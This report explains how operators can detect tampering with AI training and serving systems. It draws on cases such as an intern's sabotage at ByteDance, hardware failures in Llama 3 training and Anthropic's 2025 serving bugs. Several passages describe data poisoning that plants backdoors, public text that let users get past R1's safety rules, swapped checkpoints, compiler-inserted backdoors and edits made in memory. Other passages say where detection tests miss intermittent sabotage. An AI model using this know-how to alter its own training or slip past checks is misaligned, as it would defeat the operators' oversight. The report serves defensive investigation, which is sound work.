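# Detecting unauthorised modification of AI training and serving infrastructure

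## What can be altered in an AI system, and how an odd signal is investigated

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of learned numbers called weights. Its operator runs two sets of machines. Training machines adjust the weights on large bodies of text over weeks or months. Serving machines run the trained model to answer requests, and "serving" refers to all the software and hardware needed to do this. An unauthorised modification is a change to code, data, weights, instructions or settings that someone makes without the approval the operator requires, whatever the motive. Tampering is an unauthorised modification that a person or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) makes on purpose.

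Operators notice odd signals, such as a training run going wrong, answers getting worse, a firewall blocking a connection or a login taking longer than usual, but they rarely catch an unauthorised change directly. Bugs, faulty hardware and badly planned changes produce the same signals, so an investigator has to know both what someone could have altered and what else could explain the signal.

### From training data to a user's answer

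Most of the text for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, comes from public sources, where an outsider can plant documents without entering the company's network. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret changes to AI models, describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. The report also cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Data for the later stages is mostly private, and altering it usually takes inside access. A signal in the training data might be a burst of near-identical documents from a source that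 nobody on the data team added. The absence of such a signal is only weak evidence that the data is clean, because in one published attack a language model told exactly how the poisoning worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

Training code and settings determine what happens to the data. The settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. *Becoming the trainer*, a guide by Hawkins, a security tester at IBM, lists the places where this work is done and stored: notebooks in which engineers run code, cloud machines that do the computing, storage for the results, and a registry of models ready for use. An edit to a shared file can affect every later run that loads it. The operator might notice that a running job's settings differ from those reviewers approved.

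Training software periodically saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Someone with access to the storage could add random noise to a checkpoint, set parts of it to zero, or swap in a different model. Banerjee and Aarne consider noise and zeroing easy to detect, because developers record the model's error at each checkpoint and a damaged copy scores visibly worse. A well-made substitute may not score worse, so they recommend using checksums, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, to detect it. Hawkins looks in the access logs for a single account that downloads a model's files and then replaces them.

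All of these programs load software packages that outsiders wrote and maintain. A malicious package runs with the same rights as the program that loads it, which on a training machine may include access to data and weights. The operator might see a package version that nobody requested.

Before a model is served, a compiler may translate it into instructions for a particular chip. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that a source code review can miss logic that someone inserts during this translation, and that a contaminated build system can reinsert it after engineers have repaired the model. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) covers the same step and the inconsistencies it introduces. A possible sign of tampering is that the compiled model's outputs differ from the uncompiled original's, on the same inputs, by more than rounding error.

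A user's question then passes through request routing, the software that picks which server and which version of the model will answer. A changed routing rule could send some users to a different model without any file changing. The operator would see answers or response times that vary by server. A routine canary deployment, in which the operator first releases a change to a small share of traffic to catch faults, can produce the same pattern.

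The chosen server adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text. Editing one sentence of this prompt can change every answer within minutes, without retraining. The likely sign of such an edit is the same odd topic or phrase appearing in unrelated conversations.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with administrator rights who changes the system prompt, or the model's bias towards certain words, directly in the memory of the running process. The files on disk stay intact, so a check of those files passes. A debugging tool attaching itself to the serving process might reveal the attack. Tampering can also occur in hardware. The survey on architectural backdoors notes that a compromised chip can alter behaviour while the weights stay the same.

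### Approval and intent

Whether the operator approved a change is a separate question from whether anyone meant harm by it, though people often merge the two. A change can be unapproved but well-intentioned, or approved but malicious.

A laboratory's ordinary work consists of approved changes made without ill intent, and some of them do damage. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi reports an example in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its account of training six open models. When the team applied its mathematics training recipe to a late version of its smallest model, the model's outputs lost most of their variety, a failure called entropy collapse. The team then alternated mathematics with coding.

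An approved change can also be hostile. Banerjee and Aarne worry that chief executives and technical heads might train a model to secretly serve their private interests. They can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the review of their own conduct. This scenario is hypothetical, and the precedents they cite (Volkswagen's emissions fraud, Theranos, Enron) come from outside AI. But a check that compares changes with approvals would miss such a change, because the approval would be genuine.

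An engineer who finds the service failing at three in the morning might edit a setting on the live servers without the review that company rules require. The edit is deliberate and unauthorised, so it counts as tampering in the sense above, even though the engineer only wanted to help. An intruder who uses a stolen account to replace a model with a backdoored copy also makes an unapproved change, but intends harm. The two can look alike in the logs for the first few minutes, because in both cases someone changed a production system without approval.

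The standard definition of a security incident does not include motive. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition from a 2014 federal law. An incident either endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or breaks (or is about to break) the law or the organisation's security rules. The engineer's edit is an incident if it broke a security rule, but the failed mathematics recipe is not. It is also practical to check approval before intent, because records can often settle approval quickly, while intent may take interviews to establish and sometimes stays unknown.

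### From event to root cause

Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. Machines and programs record their activity as telemetry, and monitoring tools compare it with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour. The tools produce an alert when activity departs from the baseline or breaks a rule. For example, every 30 minutes the loss monitor in *K2-Horizon* reads the last 35 minutes of training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. It notifies the staff if the loss stays above a fixed level for five steps in a row and peaks above a slightly higher level.

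Triage is the first judgement of what an alert probably is, how urgent it is and who should look at it. Some alerts are false positives, which report something that did not happen. Others are benign true positives, which correctly report an event that turns out to be permitted or harmless. For instance, Hawkins and his colleagues have carried out the attacks in his guide for clients who hired them to test their defences. An alert about the replaced model files would have been a benign true positive.

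If the facts meet the organisation's criteria, staff declare an incident. They may also escalate it, which means passing it to people with more authority or expertise, or raising its severity. Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" only for adding resources or time, and "elevation" for involving higher management. They also advise prioritising incidents by the importance of the affected system, the effect on data and the chance of recovery, rather than by order of arrival.

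Containment stops an incident from spreading, but it can conflict with the investigation. A team that cuts off an intruder at once can't watch what the intruder does next, but waiting gives the intruder time to reach other systems. The K2 monitor contains some problems automatically. Under its second, stricter test, if ten consecutive steps all show a loss above 0.97 and the highest exceeds 1.2, the software restarts the run from a checkpoint saved before the trouble. This saves computing time, but it happens before anyone has looked for the cause, and if the trouble doesn't return, nobody has a pressing reason to look. In the first phase of the largest model's training, 69% of the episodes of abnormal loss fell on stretches that the team later discarded.

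To find the root cause, investigators reconstruct the sequence of events and identify the systems involved and the underlying weakness. Nelson and colleagues warn that if the search for other affected machines is superficial, an incident can continue indefinitely on systems nobody examined.

### One symptom: a rising training loss

Loss should fall as training proceeds, and a sudden rise is among the most visible signs that something has gone wrong. It is also common. *K2-Horizon* gives an exact test for a spike:

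z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median and the deviation come from a window covering the latest 1% of the run, so z measures how far the current loss is above its recent level, in units of its typical fluctuation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z stays below 2 for three steps. By this test, pre-training the six models produced 1,316 spikes in total across the separate runs. The team treats them as a familiar instability of pre-training.

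| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Planned change of data or restart of the optimizer | The rise begins at the exact step that the training plan gives for the change |
| Learning rate too high for this stage | The same stretch runs smoothly from an earlier checkpoint at a lower rate |
| Faulty or poisoned data | The jump returns whenever the model meets the same data again |
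| Unstable model design | The jump recurs with other data and stops after a change of design |
| Rounding errors from low numerical precision | The same steps run smoothly at higher precision |
| Faulty chip | A second computation of the same step gives a different result |
| Bug in an approved code change | The rise starts with the new version and ends when engineers undo it |
| Tampering with code, settings or weights | The files in use differ from the approved ones, and the access log shows a change without approval |

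A planned change can look alarming. When the K2 Team moved its largest model to a new mixture of data and discarded the state of the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight updates), average loss rose from 0.88 over the 2,000 steps before the change to 1.10 over the 100 steps after it. It was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps. The losses before and after the change are not comparable because the data differed. The monitor's milder test, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, would go off almost constantly on a run that averages 1.01. The team says staff must reset the thresholds when the normal range shifts.

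The timing of spikes gives some evidence about whether a high learning rate contributes to them. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the team's previous model, links many spikes to aggressive learning-rate schedules and to lag in the optimizer's estimates. Most of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training, while its learning rate was still high. In the newer runs that held the rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% came that early. This difference is consistent with the learning-rate explanation but doesn't prove it, since the models differ in other ways.

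It is harder to show that bad data caused a loss spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the training of the Ling models, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state. It recommends skipping the affected update and mixing the same data back in later. This also tests the data, because data that causes no trouble the second time was probably not bad in itself. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), on the MIST family of chemistry models, describes testing the possible explanations one at a time. The developers could not trace their spikes to any particular training example. The spikes appeared with different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into units) but not in models of fewer than ten layers, and they stopped after a change to the order of operations within each layer and to one optimizer setting. *The Role of Quantization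 in Loss Spikes* (2026) distinguishes the trigger of a spike from the instability that makes a model prone to it, so removing the triggering batch may leave the model just as unstable.

Silent data corruption, a wrong result from faulty hardware that raises no error, is the alternative explanation to tampering that can be tested most clearly. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits inside a graphics chip while it trained small models. Some faults caused brief bumps in the loss that were indistinguishable from normal training. A sudden jump in the attention logits, the scores by which a model weighs earlier words, was much stronger evidence of a fault because those scores normally change smoothly. Repeated faults raised the final loss of a 60-million-parameter model from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputing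 each suspicious step brought it back to 3.50. But the researchers switched the fault off during recomputation, whereas a real defective chip might repeat the error. They also tested only one chip. In large clusters, runs of the same model on the same input can differ slightly, which is called nondeterminism, so an operator must know how much variation is normal before treating a difference as suspicious.

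Recomputing a result cannot expose tampering, because altered code gives the same wrong answer every time, as does code with an accidental bug. To tell tampering from a bug, an investigator has to look beyond the loss curve and check the records of who changed what and who approved it.

A training loss curve without spikes does not rule out corruption either. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), one defective machine repeatedly introduced errors into the computation while its training loss stayed identical to that of a healthy machine. Corruption may therefore have been occurring for an unknown period before a spike appears.

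### What published incidents can show

Nobody outside a company sees its full list of alerts. Laws and contracts require companies to disclose some incidents, and Nelson and colleagues describe any further sharing of threat information as usually voluntary. Public cases therefore probably over-represent incidents that outsiders noticed, that the law required companies to report, or that a company had some reason to explain. Companies also choose which details to give, and readers can seldom check them against the original logs.

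A good incident report can establish that something happened, what the staff saw first and how long they took to understand it, but not the base rate, which is the share of all odd signals that come from tampering. Companies rarely publish the alerts they close as harmless, and tampering that nobody noticed leaves no report. Experiments with deliberate faults partly fill this gap, because the researchers know where the fault is and can count how often a detector misses it, though only for the faults they thought to plant. Few operators may be looking for tampering at a step such as the compiler, so a lack of public cases there is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

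## Sabotage and hardware faults in training: ByteDance and Llama 3

In the summer of 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with a colleague's work on the company's training machines. ByteDance accuses him of altering code to spoil a research team's training jobs. He now admits only to shutting down another intern's program. The incident is one of the few public cases of an insider disrupting model training, and the first reported symptom could easily have come from a faulty machine.

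### What ByteDance alleged and what the intern admits

ByteDance set out its accusation in a disciplinary notice to all staff on 5 November 2024 (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*). According to the company, the intern, Tian Keyu, tampered with code in June and July to disrupt the training jobs of a research project in his own team, because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. The dispute was probably over computing resources, as Tian has since said that he wanted to free computing power.

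Tian's internship lasted three years, according to *挑战李飞飞*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He was also first author of a paper written with ByteDance's commercial technology team that won a best paper award in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇初创企业募资3000万美元* in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. Someone in his position would normally have had good reasons to log in to the training machines and edit code there.

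ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. It reported him to his university and to two industry bodies, the Trust and Integrity Enterprise Alliance and the Enterprise Anti-Fraud Alliance (Chen, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*). The case became widely known in October, when posts about it spread on Chinese social media. According to posts described in Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, a trainee had injected code and changed parameters on a group of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in training). Some posts put the damage at up to $10 million.

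The company then confirmed the dismissal on Toutiao, its own news platform. It said the interference had affected one research project but not its online business or its large models. It also called the claims of 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". That wording does not rule out a smaller loss, and the company gave no GPU count of its own.

The story changed as people retold it. The headline on Rogelberg's article gives the $10 million figure as fact, although the article attributes it to social media. In Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, the rumour has become one about stolen GPUs and a jailed intern. The same article relays an anonymous commenter's claim that the sabotage lasted several months and wasted the team's research from that time. Mo and Goh, writing for Reuters, describe an alleged attack on the company's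 infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that its large models were not involved.

The lawsuit gives a better idea of the scale. ByteDance sued in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, which accepted the case on 25 November 2024. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that the company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. The 8 million yuan is about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million. A company has little reason to claim much less than it thinks it can prove, although a damages claim doesn't measure the damage itself.

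Tian at first denied everything. *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites ByteDance insiders who said that he blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training* gives a similar account, also from company insiders, who said that ByteDance sued because of his denials after first leaving the matter to the university. Public knowledge of Tian's position in 2024 therefore comes largely from ByteDance's side of the dispute.

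Tian gave his own account in October 2026, when Bloomberg interviewed him about his new company. IT之家 reports that he said he had closed another intern's running program to free computing power for other researchers, and that this was wrong. According to *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), from 凤凰网, another Chinese news site, he also called it a "vigilante act" and said he was paying the other intern back in kind.

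Both Chinese outlets, citing Bloomberg, report that a court found Tian in breach of contract in a civil suit that ByteDance brought, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away all his wages. Bloomberg's reporters saw the ruling. Neither outlet mentions an appeal. They also don't name the court or give the date, so the link to the Haidian suit is likely but unconfirmed.

The payment is one sixteenth of what ByteDance asked for in Haidian. ByteDance had claimed damages for infringement of its rights, but the reported ruling is based on contract. An intern could break his contract by shutting down a colleague's program or by rewriting the team's code, and the ruling does not establish which of these Tian did unless the court's findings of fact become public.

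| Claim | Where it comes from | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Tian altered code to disrupt one research project in June and July 2024 | ByteDance's notice to staff | The company's allegation; Tian admits only to closing a program |
| He closed another intern's program | Tian's interview in 2026 | His own admission |
| The disruption cost 8 million yuan | ByteDance's lawsuit | A claim; the court ordered payment of 500,000 yuan and the loss of his wages |
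| He broke his contract | Court ruling | Bloomberg saw the ruling; its findings of fact are not public |
| The disruption involved 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars | Social media | ByteDance calls the figures exaggerated; nobody has published evidence for them |
| Another intern was responsible | Tian's denial in 2024, as company insiders relate it | No public evidence; his later admission weakens it |

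### How the interference came to light

ByteDance has not explained how it noticed the problem. The only description of a symptom comes from IT之家's 2024 coverage, as relayed by 聯合新聞網. According to that account, Tian wrote destructive code into models that staff shared within the company. Training results then fluctuated and fell short of the team's expectations, and ByteDance's AML team, an internal machine-learning group, could not find the cause.

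If this is right, the first sign was erratic research results. A technical team investigated them, which suggests that staff suspected a technical fault. But nobody has published what staff actually suspected, which tests the AML team ran, who first thought of sabotage or which record led to Tian. It is also unknown how many jobs were spoiled or how ByteDance cleared the other intern whom Tian blamed. At most three months passed between the first interference in the company's account and the dismissal, counting from the start of June to the end of August.

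Some of the posts Rogelberg describes also claimed that the intern attended meetings about the trouble and pretended to know nothing. There is no evidence for this, but investigators of suspected sabotage should allow for the possibility, because an insider who hears which test comes next can avoid tampering with that run.

In a criminal case from the same city, the damage was obvious and the commands were on record, which let investigators establish what happened. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), from the Hong Kong news outlet 星岛头条, describes an engineer surnamed Wang at a Beijing technology company. In July and August 2024, his department told staff three times to move their files to new servers because it would lose its right to use the old ones. Wang acknowledged the messages, but on 3 September he logged in to the old servers, where his account still worked. He found none of his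 own department's files there, so he tried to list those of the AI games department. When the system was slow to respond, he entered a command with full administrator rights to delete everything in the directory, and went home.

Maintenance staff noticed a problem and stopped the command 17 hours later. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes of training material and models, and the training system had stopped working. Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed. He had agreed to run models secretly on the company's machines for an outside engineer, and prosecutors concluded from messages between the two that he had deleted the files to make room for the engineer's model. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

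Staff took 17 hours to react even though the training system had stopped. The reported symptom at ByteDance was much milder. A job that finishes with a disappointing result sets off no alarm, and researchers often get such results from ideas that don't work.

### How often training fails anyway

Sabotage in a large training cluster can easily be mistaken for an ordinary fault, because jobs there often fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for example to update firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

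Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' fast memory another 72. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables 35. Meta attributed only six to silent data corruption. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and it needed significant manual work from staff only three times, because software handled most of the restarts.

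The log is old and covers a single job on one generation of chips. It counts only interruptions, so it would miss a fault that spoiled the results while the job kept running. Meta had no category for sabotage, and it listed the cause of only seven stops (1.7%) as unknown, all of them timeouts in the communication between GPUs. It acknowledges that some hardware faults were only suspected, but does not say how many it confirmed. A malicious employee who killed the job once a week would have added about eight stops to the 419, and an engineer reading the log could easily have attributed them to hardware.

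A year after the Tian affair, ByteDance published incident figures for its own machines. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan et al., 2025) describes ByteRobust, the company's system for detecting failures and restarting jobs, and reports roughly 55,000 incidents across about 778,000 training jobs over three months. About 36% of the incidents were CUDA errors, which are failures reported by the GPU's software. Another 10% or so were machines running out of main memory, and about 10% were jobs that hung without an error message. In about 17%, engineers had stopped the job themselves to change its code or data.

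These shares are hard to compare with Meta's. Meta sorted its stops mostly by cause, but ByteDance's largest category, CUDA errors, is a symptom that can come from a broken chip or from a bug in the researcher's program. The number of CUDA errors is therefore a poor indication of how much of the trouble was hardware. The 17% matters more for detecting tampering, because at that rate engineers interrupted jobs to change code or data about 100 times a day. An investigator who looks only for recent changes will find many innocent ones.

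Silent data corruption is the hardware fault closest to the symptom reported at ByteDance, because the job keeps running and only the results are wrong. Google's Gemini Team (2023), in *Gemini*, expected it to affect the training of their largest model every week or two. Meta's six cases in 54 days are a similar rate, one every nine days. Both numbers depend on how hard each company looked. The experiments on defective machines described earlier showed that corruption can leave the training loss unchanged, so the true rate may be higher.

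Serving also has faults, which engineers diagnose differently from training faults. The likelihood that a given problem is sabotage depends on how common sabotage is relative to all these faults.

### Telling a saboteur from a faulty machine

When a team's training results fluctuate for no known reason, four tests can narrow down the cause. Most large operators already run some version of these tests to find bad hardware.

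The team restarts from a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared and reruns the same steps with the same data in the same order. If the problem does not return, a lasting error in the data or code becomes less likely, since it should have recurred. A passing hardware fault or a person who interfered once and then stopped could still explain the result. If the problem returns at the same step, a one-off fault is very unlikely, but bad data, a bug, a permanently defective chip and altered code all remain possible.

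Restarting from a checkpoint only helps if the checkpoint predates the damage. In IT之家's version of the ByteDance case, someone altered a shared model that other staff load at the start of their jobs, which would spoil every restart in the same way. The team would need a clean copy of that model, and could only confirm that it was clean if somebody had recorded a checksum beforehand.

A team can check whether one machine caused a training problem by rerunning the step on other hardware, using the same checkpoint and the same batch (the group of training examples the model processes in one step). If only the original machine gives the bad result, the cause is in that machine. It is usually a defective chip, but someone could also have altered a program on the machine's disk. Wiping the disk and reinstalling the software distinguishes the two, because a defective chip will keep making errors.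 If every machine gives the bad result, defective hardware is practically ruled out, and the team can turn to the code, data and settings.

Large jobs run on hundreds or thousands of machines. To find a faulty one, ByteRobust divides the machines into groups twice, in different ways, and replays the job on each group. With 16 machines numbered 0 to 15, the groups in one round are 0–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. In the other round, each group contains every fourth machine, so one group is 1, 5, 9 and 13. If the group 4–7 fails in one round and the group 1, 5, 9, 13 fails in the other, the faulty machine is 5, the only one in both groups. If somebody has altered code that all the machines load, every group fails in both rounds.

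**Comparing results bit by bit can reveal errors too small to see in the loss.** Two correct computations of the same step should agree in every digit if the software performs the same operations in the same order. The order matters because computers round after each operation. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A training job adds up numbers from many chips, so a different order of arrival can change the last digits even when nothing is wrong.

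The team therefore has to fix the order of operations and all the random choices first, and then run the step twice on a healthy machine. The comparison is usable only if the two runs agree, in which case any difference on the suspect machine points to a fault in it. ByteRobust has a small version of this test. Every machine performs one training step on a small reference model with fixed weights and input, and the system removes any machine whose output differs from the expected one. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* similarly compared machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn from production with healthy ones, using software to keep the computation identical. A match clears the machine only for the operations in the test, since some chips fail only on particular inputs or when hot.

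Like any other recomputation, a bitwise comparison misses altered code that all the machines share.

**The team compares the running code with the reviewed code** by checking the checksums of the files the job has loaded against those of the versions reviewers approved. The comparison has to cover the settings, software packages and any shared models as well as the team's own program. A difference proves that something changed without review, but it doesn't prove malice, because researchers often make quick edits to experimental code and forget to record them. If everything matches, nobody has altered those files, but someone could still have changed the program in memory or interfered with the job from outside.

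| Test | Result | What it makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from a checkpoint | Trouble does not return | Lasting error in code or data | Passing hardware fault; occasional sabotage |
| Restart from a checkpoint | Trouble returns at the same step | One-off fault | Bad data, bug, defective chip, altered code |
| Replay on other machines | Only one machine fails | Error in the shared code or data | Defective chip; software altered on that machine |
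| Replay on other machines | All machines fail | Defective chip | Bad data, bug, altered code |
| Bitwise comparison | One machine differs | Ordinary rounding differences, if healthy runs agree | Defective chip; software altered on that machine |
| Bitwise comparison | All machines agree | Defective chip, for the operations tested | Bug or altered code that all machines share |
| Comparison with reviewed code | Files differ | An explanation from hardware alone, if the change can produce the symptom | Careless edit; sabotage |
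| Comparison with reviewed code | Files match | Altered files | Approved bug, hardware fault, interference from outside the job |

None of these tests would detect what Tian admitted doing, because closing a program doesn't change its code, data or weights. The job restarts and replays without errors, and it still matches the reviewed version. On Linux, the operating system that most training clusters use, anyone with sufficient rights can end a program with a signal that stops it before it can write an error message. The operating system sends the same signal when a machine runs out of memory, which is one of the most common failures in ByteDance's statistics. The scheduler, the software that assigns machines to jobs, may also end a job to make room for a more urgent one.

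The operating system normally records when it kills a program for lack of memory, and a scheduler normally records the jobs it ends. If a program died from this signal and neither record mentions it, the death needs another explanation. If the operator logs such signals, the log shows which account sent this one. Many operators don't log them, because doing so produces a lot of data.

Intermittent sabotage is harder to find. Suppose someone has added a line of code that spoils one run in twenty, at random. The chance that ten replays all come out clean is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and an investigator would need 59 clean replays before the chance fell below 5%. A chip that fails only when it gets hot behaves in much the same way, so an engineer who sees one bad run and ten good ones will probably blame the hardware, replace the machine and stop investigating. Even with the sabotage still in place,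 there is about a 36% chance that the next twenty runs will all be clean and the replacement will seem to have worked.

Automatic repair can hide sabotage too. When ByteRobust finds no bad machine and a restart does not help, it can return the job to an earlier version of the code, which would also remove a saboteur's recent edit. The job would recover, and the records would show one more bad code change among thousands.

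Comparing many failures helps more than repeating one test. A defective machine can cause failures for any team that uses it, whereas sabotage against one team affects that team's jobs on whichever machines they run. If twenty failures in a month all hit one research project, on twenty different machines that worked normally for other teams, hardware is a poor explanation. A bug in the project's own code would produce the same pattern, however, so the comparison with the reviewed code has to come next. The pattern is also hard to see if the team always uses the same machines, or if each of its jobs occupies most of the cluster.

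Timing can add some evidence. Failures that stop while one person is on leave, or that begin soon after that person logs in, are worth checking, although any large set of records will contain a few such coincidences. Investigators should preferably take the login records and code history from a system that the research team cannot edit. They should not announce the tests to the team in advance, because a saboteur, unlike a machine, may act differently if warned.

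Even good records identify an account rather than a person. Researchers on one project sometimes share accounts or leave sessions open, and Tian's first defence was that another intern had done it. An investigator therefore needs evidence of who was using the account at the time, such as the device that opened the session, entry records for the building or, as with Wang in Beijing, the suspect's own messages.

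## Worse answers from Claude in 2025 and 2026

Faults in serving reach users within seconds, and users are often the first to notice them. Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, users of Claude, the US company Anthropic's family of models, complained that its answers had become worse. Many suspected that Anthropic had weakened the models on purpose to save computing power. The company traced the first episode to three bugs, and the second to two product decisions and one bug. By Anthropic's account, its own staff made all these changes in the ordinary course of work, so none was unauthorised. Some of the problems still lasted for weeks before anyone found the cause.

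### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers send requests through Anthropic's API (an interface for other programs) or through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this system that overlapped in time.

On 5 August the routing software began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured these servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and the servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-text servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16%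 of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, but it took until 18 September to reach every platform.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had reached a wrong server, later messages in the exchange tended to go there too. If the router had picked a server afresh each time, with 16% of requests misrouted, about 97% of users who sent 20 requests would have hit a wrong server at least once. Because of the stickiness, some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message.

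On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. With the wrong setting, the servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others received code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a company notice according to which an update to the software that runs the model degraded Opus 4.1 on the same days, for 56.5 hours in all. This is probably the same fault.

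The compiler bug had a longer history, beginning in December 2024, when engineers found that Anthropic's TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token and wrote a workaround. Before it picks a token, the software keeps only the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%. Each model is spread over many chips, and the ranking has to match across them. The engineers later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so two operations could rank different tokens first.

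In late August 2025 the engineers deployed new code that dealt with the rounding, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding another bug, which made a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes return completely wrong results.

Whether this bug appeared depended on how many requests the chips processed together, which operations ran before and after, and even whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so an engineer who repeated a user's request might well have seen a good answer. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, its small model, and undid the change there on 4 September. It also undid the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug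 there. It then switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

### How a fault hides in an average

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The change was routine and did not alter the models. It caused harm only because of a routing error introduced more than three weeks earlier. Anyone who listed recent changes to the models would have found the deployments of 25 and 26 August, which were also faulty, and could reasonably have stopped searching.

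Before a release, Anthropic normally runs evaluations (sets of test tasks with scored answers), has engineers try the model by hand and uses a canary deployment. The evaluations did not show the decline, which Anthropic says was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a bad step that annoyed the user. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

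In an invented example, Claude normally succeeds at 80% of tasks, but at 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 points, to 79.84%, a drop that noise could hide. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, to 76.8%.

The operator compares two equal groups of requests, one from before the fault and one from after. It tests at the 5% significance level, which means that it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Each group then needs roughly

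n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / d²

requests, where d is the fall in the success rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance and power.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in overall success rate (d) | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.0016 | about 980,000 |
| 16% | 0.032 | about 2,450 |

The fault is 20 times as common in the second row, and the operator needs only 1/400 as many requests, because d is squared. Anthropic has millions of users, but most of their requests have no known right answer, so nobody can score them automatically. A typical evaluation is much smaller. With 1,000 tasks in each group, the operator has an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the success rate only if it is at least about five percentage points.

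If somebody had tampered with the routing to send 0.8% of requests to a damaged model, an average over all servers would have hidden it just as well.

Testing each group of servers separately is far more sensitive. In the same example, the misconfigured servers' success rate is 20 percentage points lower than the others', and fewer than 100 tasks on each group are enough to detect the difference. But someone has to decide to split the results by server, and nobody had a reason to do that on 5 August.

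Like a small evaluation, a canary deployment produces few answers that anyone can score, because it receives only a small share of traffic. It also tests a change only under the conditions at the time of the test. The routing error affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests when it appeared, so a careful engineer watching a canary could have missed it, and a different change multiplied its effect three weeks later.

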